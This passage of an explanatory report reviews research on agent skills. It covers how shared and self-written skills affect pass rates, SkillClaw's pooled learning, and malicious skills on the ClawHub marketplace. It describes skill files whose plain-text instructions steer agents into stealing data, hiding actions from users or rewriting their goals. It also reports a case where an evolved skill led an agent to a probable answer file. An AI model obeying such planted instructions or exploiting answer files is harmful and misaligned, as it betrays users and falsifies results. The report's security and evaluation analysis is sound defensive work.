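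Some of the gain may come from the practice attempt rather than the public skills. The study did not include a control agent that made the same attempt and wrote notes without any skills to start from. But rewriting failed on SkillsBench when no curated skill was available, even though Claude had a practice attempt there too, which counts against this explanation. Liu and colleagues think it failed because rewriting amplifies useful material in the retrieved skills but seldom creates any. They had GPT-5.4 rate how well the retrieved skills covered each task, and found that rewriting worked best where coverage was already high.

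The smaller gain from search alone is also uncertain. Kang and colleagues connected their search model to Claude Code, again with Claude Opus 4.6, and ran 80 Terminal-Bench tasks five times each. Their system automatically inserted the text of up to three skills into the context, so the agent didn't have to choose. The pass rate was 65.8% with skills and 65.5% without. The average cost per run fell from $0.86 to $0.78, which fits the idea that a shared procedure can save effort without extending what an agent can do.

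### The same skills in nine configurations

A skill that works for its author's agent may not work for someone else's. Cheng and colleagues tested this by running three models in each of three harnesses on all 87 SkillsBench tasks, with and without the curated skills. The task instructions included consulting the skills, so the results mostly reflect how well agents could follow the skills, not whether they noticed them.

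| Pass rates without and with skills | Codex | OpenCode | OpenClaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.2%, then 54.0% | 24.1%, then 43.7% | 30.7%, then 47.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.1%, then 44.4% | 36.4%, then 48.3% | 35.6%, then 50.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3%, then 6.9% | 13.4%, then 24.5% | 3.5%, then 17.2% |

The skills raised the average pass rate in all nine configurations, by between 4.6 and 19.5 points. This is strong evidence that written procedures transfer between models and harnesses. In every harness, GPT-5.5 started ahead of Qwen and gained more, so the skills widened the gap between them. For GPT-5.5, the harness mattered about as much as the skills, since the model scored nearly the same in OpenCode with skills as in Codex without them.

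Results for individual tasks were less consistent. On 32 of the 87 tasks (36.78%), the same skills raised the pass rate in at least one configuration and lowered it in at least one other. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch between some skills and some configurations.

However, chance could account for much of that figure. Each configuration had only three runs per condition, and a difference of one run counted as a gain or a loss. If a skill had no effect on a task that every configuration passed half the time, each configuration would still have a 34% chance of showing an apparent gain and a 34% chance of showing an apparent loss. Across nine configurations, the task would show at least one apparent gain and one apparent loss about 95% of the time. This would happen much less often on tasks that agents almost always pass or almost always fail, but the true share of mixed effects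 could still be well below 36.78%.

The records of individual runs are better evidence. One task is to produce a good exam timetable by any method. Its skills favour integer programming, which describes the whole problem as equations and has a solver search for the best answer. Without skills, DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs, at least one of them by starting from a rough timetable and improving it step by step. With the skills, it ran out of time in all three. In one, it left some numbers out of the equations, corrected them, and spent the remaining time debugging the search.

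GPT-5.5 passed all three runs in the same harness with the same skills. In one run its solver also stopped before finishing, but GPT-5.5 switched to a simpler method, kept a timetable that met the requirements and checked the final files. The skill recommended a sound method, but only GPT-5.5 of the two models could carry it out or abandon it when it failed.

### Failures from relevant skills

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched for such failures systematically in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode on tasks from SkillsBench and from SWE-Skills-Bench, which contains programming tasks in existing code repositories. In each run, the agent had no skill, a curated skill, or one of up to five public skills with similar descriptions.

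The researchers then compared pairs of runs that differed only in the skill available. If one run failed and the other passed, they read the records to see whether the skill had caused the failure. They confirmed 125 such failures. They also found 182 cases in which both runs passed, but one skill increased both the text and the time the agent used, more than doubling at least one of them.

Only two of the 125 failures came from a skill that plainly did not apply to the task. In 82, the agent followed a relevant skill but got a required part of the task wrong or omitted it. When one task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, the agent divided net exports by GDP but did not multiply by 100, so every answer was 100 times too small. Another task required a question-answering program with adjustable settings, including the choice of language model. The skill's example covered settings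 for searching documents but not for choosing the model, and the agent left out the model setting too. In 24 other failures, the agent produced plausible files but put them in the wrong place.

These cases cannot show how often skills cause failures, because the researchers set out to collect failures. In 87 of the 125, the successful run used a different skill, which shows that the first skill was worse than an alternative but not that it was worse than having no skill. In the other 38, the agent failed with a skill and passed without one. Each pair compares single runs, so a few differences may be due to chance despite the manual checks.

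The most common reason for high costs was excessive checking, which accounted for 67 of the 182 cases. The length of the skill's main text accounted for another 43. In the cases of excessive checking, agents repeated tests, rebuilt programs or worked through long checklists after they had finished the main work. This complicates the advice that more public skills should include steps for verifying results. Checking once that the incident report exists costs little, but running every available test may cost more than the task itself.

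### Choosing by what a skill can do

Relevant skills can still fail, so a registry needs a better way to rank them. Cheng and colleagues examined this with the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill. For each task, they searched 37,596 marketplace skills, excluding the task's own. They narrowed the results by keyword and then by meaning, and had Claude Opus 4.6 choose the five most relevant. They ran each skill separately in each model's best configuration.

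In 16 of 69 combinations of task and configuration, at least one lower-ranked skill had a higher pass rate than the skill ranked most relevant. One task required the agent to clean medical laboratory data and convert it to common units. The top-ranked skill was a medical unit converter, which works only if the user knows the original unit. The data did not always give the unit, so the agent had to work it out from the normal range for each test. The second-ranked skill explained how to do this and how to remove incomplete records.

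The researchers then reranked the five skills by how well they supported each operation that a task required. Claude divided the task into operations and labelled the skill's support for each as full, partial, absent or conflicting. The score is:

Match = (F + 0.5P − C) / N

F, P and C are the numbers of operations that the skill fully supports, partly supports and conflicts with, and N is the total number of operations. Suppose filing an incident report has four operations: entering the code, attaching files, submitting the form and confirming the filing. A skill for another company's system might fully support attaching and submitting, partly support confirming, and conflict with this task's instructions by having the agent enter the code last. Its score would be (2 + 0.5 − 1) / 4 = 0.375.

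| Configuration | No skill | SkillsBench's own skill | Top public skill by relevance | Top public skill after reranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% | 20.3% |

Reranking raised the pass rate of the first choice by 4.35 percentage points in two configurations and 5.80 in the third. Each configuration ran 23 tasks three times, so these gains amount to three or four more successful runs out of 69. The researchers devised the method after seeing results on the same tasks, and they acknowledge that it needs testing on new ones. Judging skills by their operations is sensible, but these results are weak evidence of how much it helps.

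The top public skill in the table helped more than the public skills in Liu and colleagues' April study. It gave GPT-5.5 almost half the benefit of SkillsBench's own skill and gave DeepSeek nearly three-quarters, while public skills in the April study gave Claude only about a fifth of the benefit of curated ones. The difference in method probably explains much of this gap. In the October study, Cheng and colleagues gave the agent one public skill with an instruction to use it, while Claude in the April study could choose from five and usually loaded none. The October study also considered only skills with at least 100 downloads and used tasks that needed just one skill.

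### Organising several skills

Many tasks need more than one skill, and a folder of skills doesn't show how they fit together. On the 41 tasks with at least three skills, Cheng and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the same set. Agents received the skills alone, or with an order of use, a plan of stages with a goal for each, or a dependency graph. The graph specified which files each step had to produce and which later steps needed them.

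Agents did best, or tied for best, with the graph. Compared with the skills alone, it raised the pass rate from 52.0% to 58.5% for GPT-5.5, from 39.8% to 51.2% for DeepSeek and from 21.1% to 27.6% for Qwen. The plan of stages did as well as the graph for DeepSeek and came within about three percentage points of it for the other two models. The graph's extra benefit appeared mostly on the 11 tasks with five or six skills.

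In one task, the agent had to read dates and totals from photographed receipts and put them in a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the graph and failed all nine under the other three arrangements. The graph required it to save the text from each receipt before extracting the figures. In one run it found doubtful values, went back to the saved text to correct them and rebuilt the spreadsheet.

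The researchers wrote these plans by hand for each task. They did not test the plans without the skills, so a good plan might have helped on its own. But their results suggest that installing several good skills is not enough, and that a person or program also has to plan how the results of one skill will reach the next.

### Turning a listing into a capability elsewhere

A registry can do some of the work once for all its users. It can index the full text of every skill, which Kang and colleagues found more effective than indexing names and descriptions. It can also group near copies, so an agent does not have to choose between five versions of one skill. Cheng and colleagues recommend that each skill come with a record of the operations it supports and the tasks and configurations in which it has been tested.

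A registry would need about 1.8 million runs to test each of 34,198 skills on one task in nine configurations, with three runs with the skill and three without in each configuration. At $0.40 each, roughly what Vals AI paid per attempt with the cheaper DeepSeek model, the runs would cost about $740,000, and tests would need repeating as authors changed their skills. A registry could more easily test its most popular skills and collect reports of failures for the rest. Dong and colleagues built a tool that could help sort such reports. Given a failed run and a successful one, it identified the same cause as human reviewers in 111 of 125 failures.

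Fitting a skill to a particular task is harder to do centrally. Liu and colleagues also tried improving each retrieved skill without reference to the task, as a registry could do in advance. An agent invented sample requests, compared its results with and without the skill, and revised the skill. For Claude, this added 1.9 points when the collection included the curated skills and 1.9 on Terminal-Bench, whereas rewriting for the specific task had added 8.1 and 4.1.

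This weakens the economic case for learning once and sharing the result. In the earlier incident-report example, sharing paid off if the steps that n agents saved by not discovering the procedure themselves, n(d − f), exceeded the w steps spent writing and checking it. If m organisations each need a steps to adapt the skill to their own systems, the condition becomes:

n(d − f) > w + ma

With a thousand agents, the shared procedure saves 32,000 steps before counting the steps spent adapting it. If the agents belong to ten organisations that each spend 200 steps on this, adaptation takes 2,000 steps. If every agent works in a different organisation and needs 40 steps, adaptation takes 40,000, more than sharing saves. The rewriting method that worked best for Claude is close to this second case, because the agent attempts the whole task before it writes the adapted skill. The method can still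 be worthwhile for the higher pass rate, or if other agents with the same kind of task can reuse the adapted version.

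## SkillClaw and other systems in which agents write the skills

People have to write skills, and each organisation may then have to adapt them, which offsets some of the work that sharing saves. Agents could do both jobs, since they run into the awkward cases during their own work. But in SkillsBench, the first large test of this idea, agents passed fewer tasks with skills they had written themselves than with no skills.

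### Skills that nobody has tried

Li and colleagues split each task between two sessions. In the first, an agent read the task, looked around the container and wrote one or more skills, using Anthropic's skill-creator (a skill for writing skills). The agent had instructions not to solve the task. In the second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills.

| Configuration | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
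| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-generated skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points. Each configuration is missing three to eight of its 261 runs, too few to explain the drop even if all of them had passed.

The researchers read the records of the runs where the conditions differed most and found three causes. First, agents often did not open the skills. In 10 of 12 audited runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent did not list, read or mention them.

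Second, writing a skill could prevent the task from being completed. In Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial. When the task was to convert a 3D scene to another file format, the first agent worked out a correct conversion but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The trial ended while that agent was still writing SKILL.md.

Third, some skills stated mistakes as fact. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent wrote in its skill that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres, and included a script to convert them. Both later runs used the script without question and got a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill warned against this assumption. Ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept millimetres too, so the unit was open to interpretation. The generated skill, however, had presented one reading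 as certain.

These causes don't fully explain the results. A skill that an agent never opens can't lower its score, and in the Codex and Gemini CLI configurations the agents wrote the skills beforehand, so the writing took no time from the task. Yet scores fell the most in these two configurations. The audit covered only a few extreme cases, so other causes may have contributed.

The clearest success is no more encouraging. On a task about a web page whose layout kept shifting, Claude Code passed every run with the skill it wrote and none with the curated one. But its skill named the faulty components and listed every page element that the test checked, so it would be of no use for a different web page.

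### Skills that an agent tests and revises

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, had agents write skills that did better than human-curated ones. They used 83 SkillsBench tasks and ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in Codex, with five runs per task:

| Source of the skill | Pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| The agent, just before attempting the task | 42.9% |
| No skill | 45.5% |
| Anthropic's skill-creator, without human help | 48.0% |
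| SkillEvolver, an earlier system that revises a skill over two rounds | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ with its original procedure | 55.9% |
| Human-curated skills | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ after improving its own procedure | 60.7% |

Skill∞ starts with a skill template that names the task but contains no specific guidance. A meta agent has other agents attempt training tasks with this skill, then reads the records to find out why they failed. It writes one or two revised versions and notes, for each, what it expects to improve and what result would prove that expectation wrong. The system then scores the versions on validation tasks.

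A separate reviewer sees the versions and the evidence but not the meta agent's reasoning. It rejects a version that makes no substantive change, that agents never load, or that they could not use as written. The meta agent chooses which version to build on and repeats the process, for up to four new versions per skill.

In one example, agents had to export the parts of a 3D scene, and the starting skill failed every test run. During training, the individual parts passed but the merged ones did not. The meta agent compared the failed output with the program that had produced the correct answers and found that the agents had missed two rules, one about which group each part belongs to and the other about which coordinates to use. It added a script that applied both rules. With the new skill, agents passed all five test runs.

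The meta agent's procedure is itself a skill, so the system can revise it in the same way, scoring each revision by how much it improves the skills made with it. The original procedure let the meta agent adopt a version that only tied with its predecessor, as long as the change addressed a known failure. The revised procedure also requires evidence of progress on that failure, and the share of tied versions the meta agent adopted fell from 83% to 54%. Tao and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, but they acknowledge that the gains are limited to what a skill can express because the model's weights stay fixed.

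Both studies tested skills that an agent wrote just before the task, and in both these skills lowered the pass rate, though only by 2.6 points in the newer study. Skill∞'s meta agent did better because it could test its guesses against the results of training runs. It could also read the training tasks' reference solutions and the source code of their tests, while SkillsBench's skill writers had only the task and its environment.

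This feedback also makes the comparison with human-curated skills somewhat unfair. SkillsBench forbids contributors to tailor a skill to a test, whereas Skill∞ revises skills until they pass tests. The training tasks come from a dataset released with SkillEvolver, and the more closely they resemble the test tasks, the less reliable the 60.7% is as a guide to performance on other work. The lead over human-curated skills also depends heavily on five mathematics tasks, where Skill∞ passed 92% of runs and human-curated skills 40%. Without those tasks, the lead shrinks from 4.3 points to about 1.2.

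Human-curated skills still did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. Agents never passed 13 of the tasks without a skill but passed them at least 40% of the time with a human-curated one. Skill∞ passed only 29.2% of runs on those tasks, which suggests that trial and error often fails to recover what a specialist knows.

*SkillSmith* (2026) describes a system that builds skills for locally deployed agents, and it provides further evidence that agents can write useful skills. On three sets of tasks, the first version of its skills added 30.0 to 43.5 points over no skills, while later revisions added only 1.2 to 12.3. When the researchers cut the first version down to its main procedure, five rounds of revision did not make up the difference. The pass rate on training tasks peaked at 75.4%, compared with 85.0% for the full version.

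### From many users' sessions to one skill

Skill∞ needs practice tasks with automatic tests, which most office work lacks. SkillClaw (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, instead learns from people's ordinary use of their agents. The team designed it to work with OpenClaw and similar harnesses, and to pass a lesson from one user's session to every other user the next day.

One of its skills, validate-file-existence, shows how the process works. In the team's experiment, agents working on search tasks often failed because of problems with their input files.

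Each agent uploads a record of its session, including the user's request, the agent's actions, the result or error from each tool, and the final answer. If a task failed, the intermediate steps can show why, for example that the agent tried to read a missing file, which the final answer alone might not show.

The system then groups the sessions by the skills they used. For a skill s, the group is:

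G(s) = {τᵢ : s ∈ Kᵢ}

Here τᵢ is one session and Kᵢ is the set of skills used in it. The system groups sessions that used no skill separately and searches them for useful procedures that nobody has written down yet.

An agent called the evolver reads each group and can refine the skill, create a new one or skip the group. It uses successful sessions to decide which instructions to keep, and failed ones to decide what to change. Its own instructions tell it to prefer small edits, to check whether a failure came from the skill, the agent's own mistake or an outage, and to skip the group if the evidence is unclear. For example, it may replace a server's port number only if the evidence clearly shows that the number has changed, such as when several sessions failed with the old number and succeeded with a new one.

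In this case the evolver created a skill telling agents to confirm that an input file exists before reading it. That night, the system picked relevant tasks from the day's sessions and ran them in users' idle environments with and without the new skill. The model judged which results were better, considering both success and stability, and accepted the skill. The system then sent it to every agent for the second day. The score on search tasks rose from 22.7% to 30.0%.

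The evolver made three proposals to build on this success, but the validation step rejected them all. It proposed a skill for correcting a wrong file path on the second night, a stricter check on the fourth night, and a search of the whole workspace for the missing file on the sixth night.

Companies can already push a skill to all their staff, through Anthropic's central provisioning, for example. SkillClaw also automates writing and approving skills, without requiring any action from users.

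### Six days with eight simulated users

Ma and colleagues tested SkillClaw with eight simulated users for six days. The users' agents worked on WildClawBench, a set of 60 tasks such as arranging meetings, searching for papers and making posters. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max did everything, including the users' tasks, the writing of skills and the overnight judging. The study reports results for four of the benchmark's six categories:

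| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | Gain (points) | Overnight proposals accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | 6.3 | 1 of 3 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.6% | 11.8 | 1 of 5 |
| Creative synthesis | 11.6% | 21.8% | 10.2 | 1 of 6 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.0% | 32.0% | 8.0 | 3 of 5 |

The system rejected 13 of the 19 proposals that contained new text. If its judgments were right, most of the proposed lessons would not have helped, which is a good reason to test them before sharing them.

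Most of the accepted skills contained facts about the environment. Besides the file check, one was an instruction to make sure the task's workspace was set up. The safety skills covered how to save changes when Git, a version-control program, refused an upload, and how to copy a repository into the right folder. WildClawBench's safety tasks include resisting malicious instructions and detecting leaks, but none of the accepted skills dealt with these. The main exception to the focus on environment facts was a skill for turning Slack messages into a briefing for a company's board. The evolver rewrote that skill as a strict sequence of steps.

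A smaller test with three requests fits this pattern. After one round of learning, the score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had lacked only details such as the output path or format. The score for working out deadlines, which takes more judgment, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

### Why the reported gains are too high

Some of the gains in the main test came from retesting unchanged skills. On the third night, the evolver proposed no new text for search tasks, so the system retested the existing skills, and the reported score rose from 30.0% to 34.6%. The same happened in the safety category on the fourth night. The score had been 24.0% after three accepted changes, and it rose to 32.0% when the system retested the same skills.

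Retesting the same skills could therefore change a score by 4.5 to 8 points. The gain in social interaction (6.3 points) and the first gain in search (7.3) fall within that range, so chance may account for much of both. Only the gain in creative synthesis (10.2) was clearly larger.

The reported scores could also hardly fall, because each day's figure is the result for the best set of skills found so far, carried forward until another set scores higher. In social interaction, for example, the score is exactly 60.34% for five days in a row. Keeping the highest of several noisy results raises the score even if the skills have no effect. If a set of skills has a true score of 24%, and repeated tests are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest of six results will average about 29%.

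According to Ma and colleagues' log, the validation step accepted only the file check and rejected the planning skill. This does not support their claim that search improved because of several skill updates, starting with file checks and moving on to better planning.

The study also used the users' tasks both to develop the skills and to score them, and it reports no results on unseen tasks. This matters because a skill can help an agent exploit a benchmark. In one published example, which involved finding objects in images, the evolved skill told the agent to look for useful files nearby, and the files the agent found included gt_boxes.json. "gt" usually stands for "ground truth", so the file may have contained the correct answers. The paper presents this as an improvement in handling incomplete environments.

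### The missing comparison

Even a reliable gain would not show that sharing caused it, since each agent might have learned as much from its own sessions. Let F be the score with fixed skills, P the score when each user's agent learns alone, and S the score when all agents learn together. Then:

S − F = (P − F) + (S − P)

The first term on the right is the benefit of learning, and the second is the benefit of sharing. SkillClaw's test compares shared learning with the initial skills and has no condition in which each agent learns alone, so it cannot separate the two terms.

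In theory, sharing should help because a group of users runs into a given problem sooner than a single user does. Suppose each user has a 5% chance of meeting a particular problem on any day. A single user would meet it after 20 days on average. Among eight users, the chance that at least one meets it on a given day is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, so the average wait is about three days. Sharing should help most with problems that are rare for each user but common across the group, provided the same solution works for everyone.

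*Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It compared one library shared across many problems with a separate library for each problem. The shared library did better, especially when the system had more computing power. This is evidence that lessons carry over between problems, but the study did not involve different users with their own software and habits.

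Studies also need a control group to show how much scores vary by chance. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) compares agents that operate desktop programs using a growing skill library with an identical system whose library stays empty. Once the first skills were available, the agents with the growing library scored higher on average in all four programs, by 5.7 to 18.6 points. In the word processor Writer, the difference was 11.8 points, but it had already been 9.1 points while both libraries were empty. Because there was only one long run per program and condition, the researchers treat the comparison as descriptive.

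### Deciding which experience should change a skill

SkillClaw evaluates a proposed skill by running it. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on evaluating the experience the proposal is based on. A skill should not get credit for a session that succeeded despite it, or blame for one that failed because a website was down.

SkillsVote divides each session into subtasks, each with one goal, one main source of evidence about the outcome, and at most one skill. It records whether each subtask succeeded and why, distinguishing the effects of the skill from those of the agent's own exploration, the environment and the method of judging the result. It also identifies which parts of the skill the agent used, and anything new that might be useful again.

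In SkillsVote, a subtask can change the library only if it succeeded and produced a reusable discovery. The system combines discoveries that support the same change, then makes the smallest edit that covers them. It creates a new skill if a discovery lies outside the existing skill's purpose, and it skips evidence that is weak or repeats what the skill already contains.

Suppose the incident-reporting system starts to require a location code. One agent follows the shared skill, gets an error, finds the code on another page and files the report. SkillsVote would attribute the discovery to the agent's exploration and add the code to the skill. If a second agent fails because the system is offline, SkillsVote might keep that record for diagnosis but would not edit the skill. SkillClaw's evolver has instructions to make similar distinctions, but it can propose a correction from failed sessions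 alone, whereas SkillsVote does so only after an agent finds something that works.

Liu and colleagues tested SkillsVote on a stream of tasks with three OpenAI models in Codex. The library started empty and grew as the agent worked. Compared with having no skills, the pass rate rose by 0.9 to 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and by 1.2 to 2.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks from real code repositories. These gains are small. The smallest equal four more successful runs out of 445 on the first benchmark and nine more out of 731 on the second. But the pass rate rose in all six combinations of model and benchmark. If the skills made no difference and the six results were independent, all six would rise in about one in 64 experiments.

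A simpler method, which turned finished sessions into skills without identifying what caused each result, did worse overall. It matched SkillsVote in one of the six combinations, but in three it scored lower than using no skills, by up to 4.1 points. This supports selecting experience carefully, although the two methods may also differ in other ways.

A carefully built library can still harm an agent that sees all of it. On the hard Terminal-Bench tasks, giving the agent the whole library it had learned led to average losses of 6.7 points and gains of only 3.3. When SkillsVote first selected skills for the task, gains and losses were both 6.0 points, so the library neither helped nor hurt overall.

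Skills learned from closely related work helped more. Liu and colleagues built a library from earlier sessions on Terminal-Bench Pro, a related benchmark, then froze it and used it on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Model | No skills | Library learned from related tasks | 10,000 curated public skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 58.9% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7% | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 81.2% | 78.1% |

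The learned library beat the public one for every model. An organisation whose agents do similar work every day may therefore gain more from its own records than from a public marketplace. The benefit was much smaller for GPT-5.5, partly because it had fewer failures to correct. As with Skill∞, the system had access to test results and reference answers after each earlier task, which most organisations would not have.

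*Skill-V* (2026) provides further evidence that it helps to validate revisions and correct old skills. Its system trains a model and a skill library together. With the trained model held fixed, replacing the initial library with the evolved one raised the success rate by 6.3 points, to 95.3%. Adding new skills without correcting old ones worked less well than doing both. Blocking unsupported revisions also improved performance substantially, because a correctly formatted revision could still make a skill less reliable.

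SkillClaw's code is public, and its authors expect the system to improve with more users and more varied tasks. Its users were simulated, and SkillsVote and Skill∞ ran on benchmarks, so these studies cannot show how such systems perform in people's daily work. Li says SkillClaw learns over "deployment rounds", but these were the six simulated days.

### What the sessions reveal

Pooling sessions from real users would raise privacy problems that simulated users do not have. In one SkillClaw test, a user asked the agent to go through recent messages and list everything that needed doing. With a real user, the system would upload tool results containing private conversations. Other tasks involved email and calendars. The system would also upload messages from colleagues who had not chosen to use SkillClaw.

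SkillClaw compresses each session before the evolver reads it, cutting long entries to about 400 characters and adding a summary. This does little for privacy, because a password or a medical diagnosis fits in 400 characters.

Private details could also end up in the shared skills. The evolver's instructions are to preserve server addresses, ports and file paths, since a skill is most useful when it contains details an agent could not guess. These details may be confidential, and if several companies used the same library, one company's internal addresses could appear in a skill that another company uses. The published instructions do not require the evolver to remove names, passwords or client details, and Ma and colleagues do not discuss privacy.

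SkillClaw tests skills overnight by rerunning tasks from the day's sessions in idle user environments, so one user's request, including any private details, might run on another user's computer. Rerunning a task can also repeat its real effects. If the task was to file an incident report, testing the old and new skills could file it twice more. A benchmark can avoid this by using simulated services, but a company would need a test version of its reporting system.

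An organisation could reduce these risks by pooling sessions only among staff who already have access to the same information. Alternatively, each agent could write its own lesson locally and upload only that. The central evolver would then receive much less private data, but it could not compare the original sessions to check whether the lesson was right. Requiring the same lesson from several users before sharing it would help with both problems, since a detail that appears in only one person's sessions is more likely to be private and less likely to help anyone else. However, rare but useful discoveries would take longer to spread.

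### When everyone receives a wrong lesson

The millimetre mistake in SkillsBench affected a few runs of one task. If a system like SkillClaw accepted the same skill, every agent would have it by the next morning. False lessons can come from the sessions of honest users, and an attacker among the users could also plant one.

The incident-reporting system, for example, displays a success message even when a filing has failed. Suppose agents that skip the final check finish sooner and appear to succeed just as often, so the evolver removes the check. The overnight test relies on the same message, so the shorter skill looks equally successful and more efficient, and it is accepted. If a thousand agents each file two reports a day and 5% of filings fail silently, they will lose 100 reports a day.

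More sessions would not correct this mistake, because each lost report looks like another success. Every agent now has the new skill, so no new sessions use the old one for comparison. A validation test can catch the error only if it checks the result itself, in this case by searching for the report in the system.

A gradual release would limit the damage. If the new skill went to 50 of the thousand agents first, they would lose about five reports a day. The other 950 would provide a comparison, but someone would still have to count the reports that arrived.

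The operator also needs a way to restore the old version. Li counts this as part of managing a changing library, along with keeping records of where each skill came from. SkillClaw's evolver has instructions to save every earlier version with the evidence for each change, but one of the system's two modes rebuilds the workspace each round and does not automatically keep this history. Restoring the old skill would stop further losses, but someone would still have to find out which reports were missing and file them again.

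## ClawHub: how unsafe skills spread and how they are caught

In January 2026, the only restriction on publishing a skill to ClawHub, the public marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, was that the publisher needed a GitHub account at least a week old (The Hacker News, 2026). SkillClaw, by contrast, tests a new skill before sharing it. OpenClaw runs on its user's own computer, where it can execute commands, open files and use the network, so a skill that misleads the agent can do a lot of damage.

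### Hundreds of malicious listings

According to the security site Secure Blink, attackers began uploading malicious skills on January 27. Koi (2026), a security company, then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It traced 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. On February 2, VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, described an account with 314 skills, all malicious, in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). Underhill (2026) covered Koi's audit the next day in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*.

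Most of the ClawHavoc skills posed as popular tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and YouTube summarisers. Another 29 had names close to "clawhub", to catch people who mistyped it. The skills' documentation looked professional but told users to install another program first, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The trick remained common, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake prerequisite in 607 of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills it examined.

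Other skills did what they advertised but also harmed the user. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a finance skill that sent every request, including the user's portfolio details, through the attacker's server.

By February 16, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. These are counts of listings, so they don't show how many people installed the skills or lost anything.

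OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, first let users report skills, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported. On February 7, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, the project announced that VirusTotal would scan every published skill. On June 1 it announced that it would add another scanner, from the chip company NVIDIA, and check skills before listing them. OpenClaw conceded in that announcement that skill files' reputation for being insecure "is earned".

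### Harm written in plain language

Like skills, ordinary software packages can steal passwords and often run with the user's permissions. But a skill can also cause harm through the text that the agent reads. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) calls harmful directions in this text the instruction channel and harmful scripts the code channel.

Someone could republish the incident-report skill with an extra step that has the agent email a copy of each report to an outside "archive" address. A scan of the scripts would find nothing wrong, because the folder contains no harmful code. The agent would send the email from the user's own account, so the mail server would handle it like any other message.

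VirusTotal found a real case of this kind, a skill called "Yahoo Finance". No antivirus program flagged it, because the skill contained almost no code and only told users to download the malware from elsewhere.

Sometimes the harm is visible only when someone reads several files together. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for troubleshooting remote access. Its instructions had the agent prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, its settings added the user's cloud login details to the bundle, and its script uploaded everything to an outside server. Each step could be innocent in a support tool, so a scanner that checks one file at a time may miss the theft.

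Most attackers so far have used the instruction channel to deliver familiar kinds of malware. *MalSkillBench* concludes that most of its real-world sample is ordinary supply-chain abuse adapted to skills. It also describes two skills that rewrote the agent's identity and goals, an attack that would have no effect in a normal software package.

### Careless skills and malicious skills

A skill can be dangerous even if its author meant no harm. VirusTotal lists passwords left in files, excessive permissions and sloppy handling of user input among the common faults, and links them to people publishing AI-written code without a security review. Such faults account for most of the unsafe skills in most published estimates.

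The best-known figure comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which searched 31,132 skills for potentially dangerous patterns and found that 26.1% had at least one. In a test on 200 skills, 86.7% of the skills its scanner flagged were vulnerable, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones. The false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, and the study gives a range of 23% to 30% for the share of vulnerable skills. Only 5.2% of the skills had severe patterns that suggested malicious intent.

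A stricter definition of a vulnerability gives a much lower rate. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) scanned 2,197 skills, of which 610 were translations or adapted copies of others. After three independent analysts assessed the findings, 41 distinct vulnerabilities remained, and the researchers built a working attack for each. That is about one vulnerability for every 39 skills, not counting the copies. Only one was high severity, and nine were medium. In 21 cases, an outsider could control the code or commands the skill ran.

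In *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues looked for deliberate attacks. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, and used word patterns and a language model to select 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys as bait, and recorded its network connections and file access. In these runs, 762 skills did something suspicious. Two researchers then reviewed the logs and code and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. One actor had published more than half of the malicious skills.

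The 157 skills contained 632 vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md files, including hidden instructions and requests to keep things from the user, and only 8.5% in scripts.

Wang and colleagues scanned 150,108 distinct skills from seven registries, including ClawHub and skills.sh, and flagged 620 as potentially malicious. People reviewed all 620 and confirmed 400 as malicious, or 0.27% of all the skills scanned. Almost 90% of the confirmed skills were for stealing data.

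| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Any potentially dangerous pattern | 26.1% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Severe signs of malicious intent | 5.2% |
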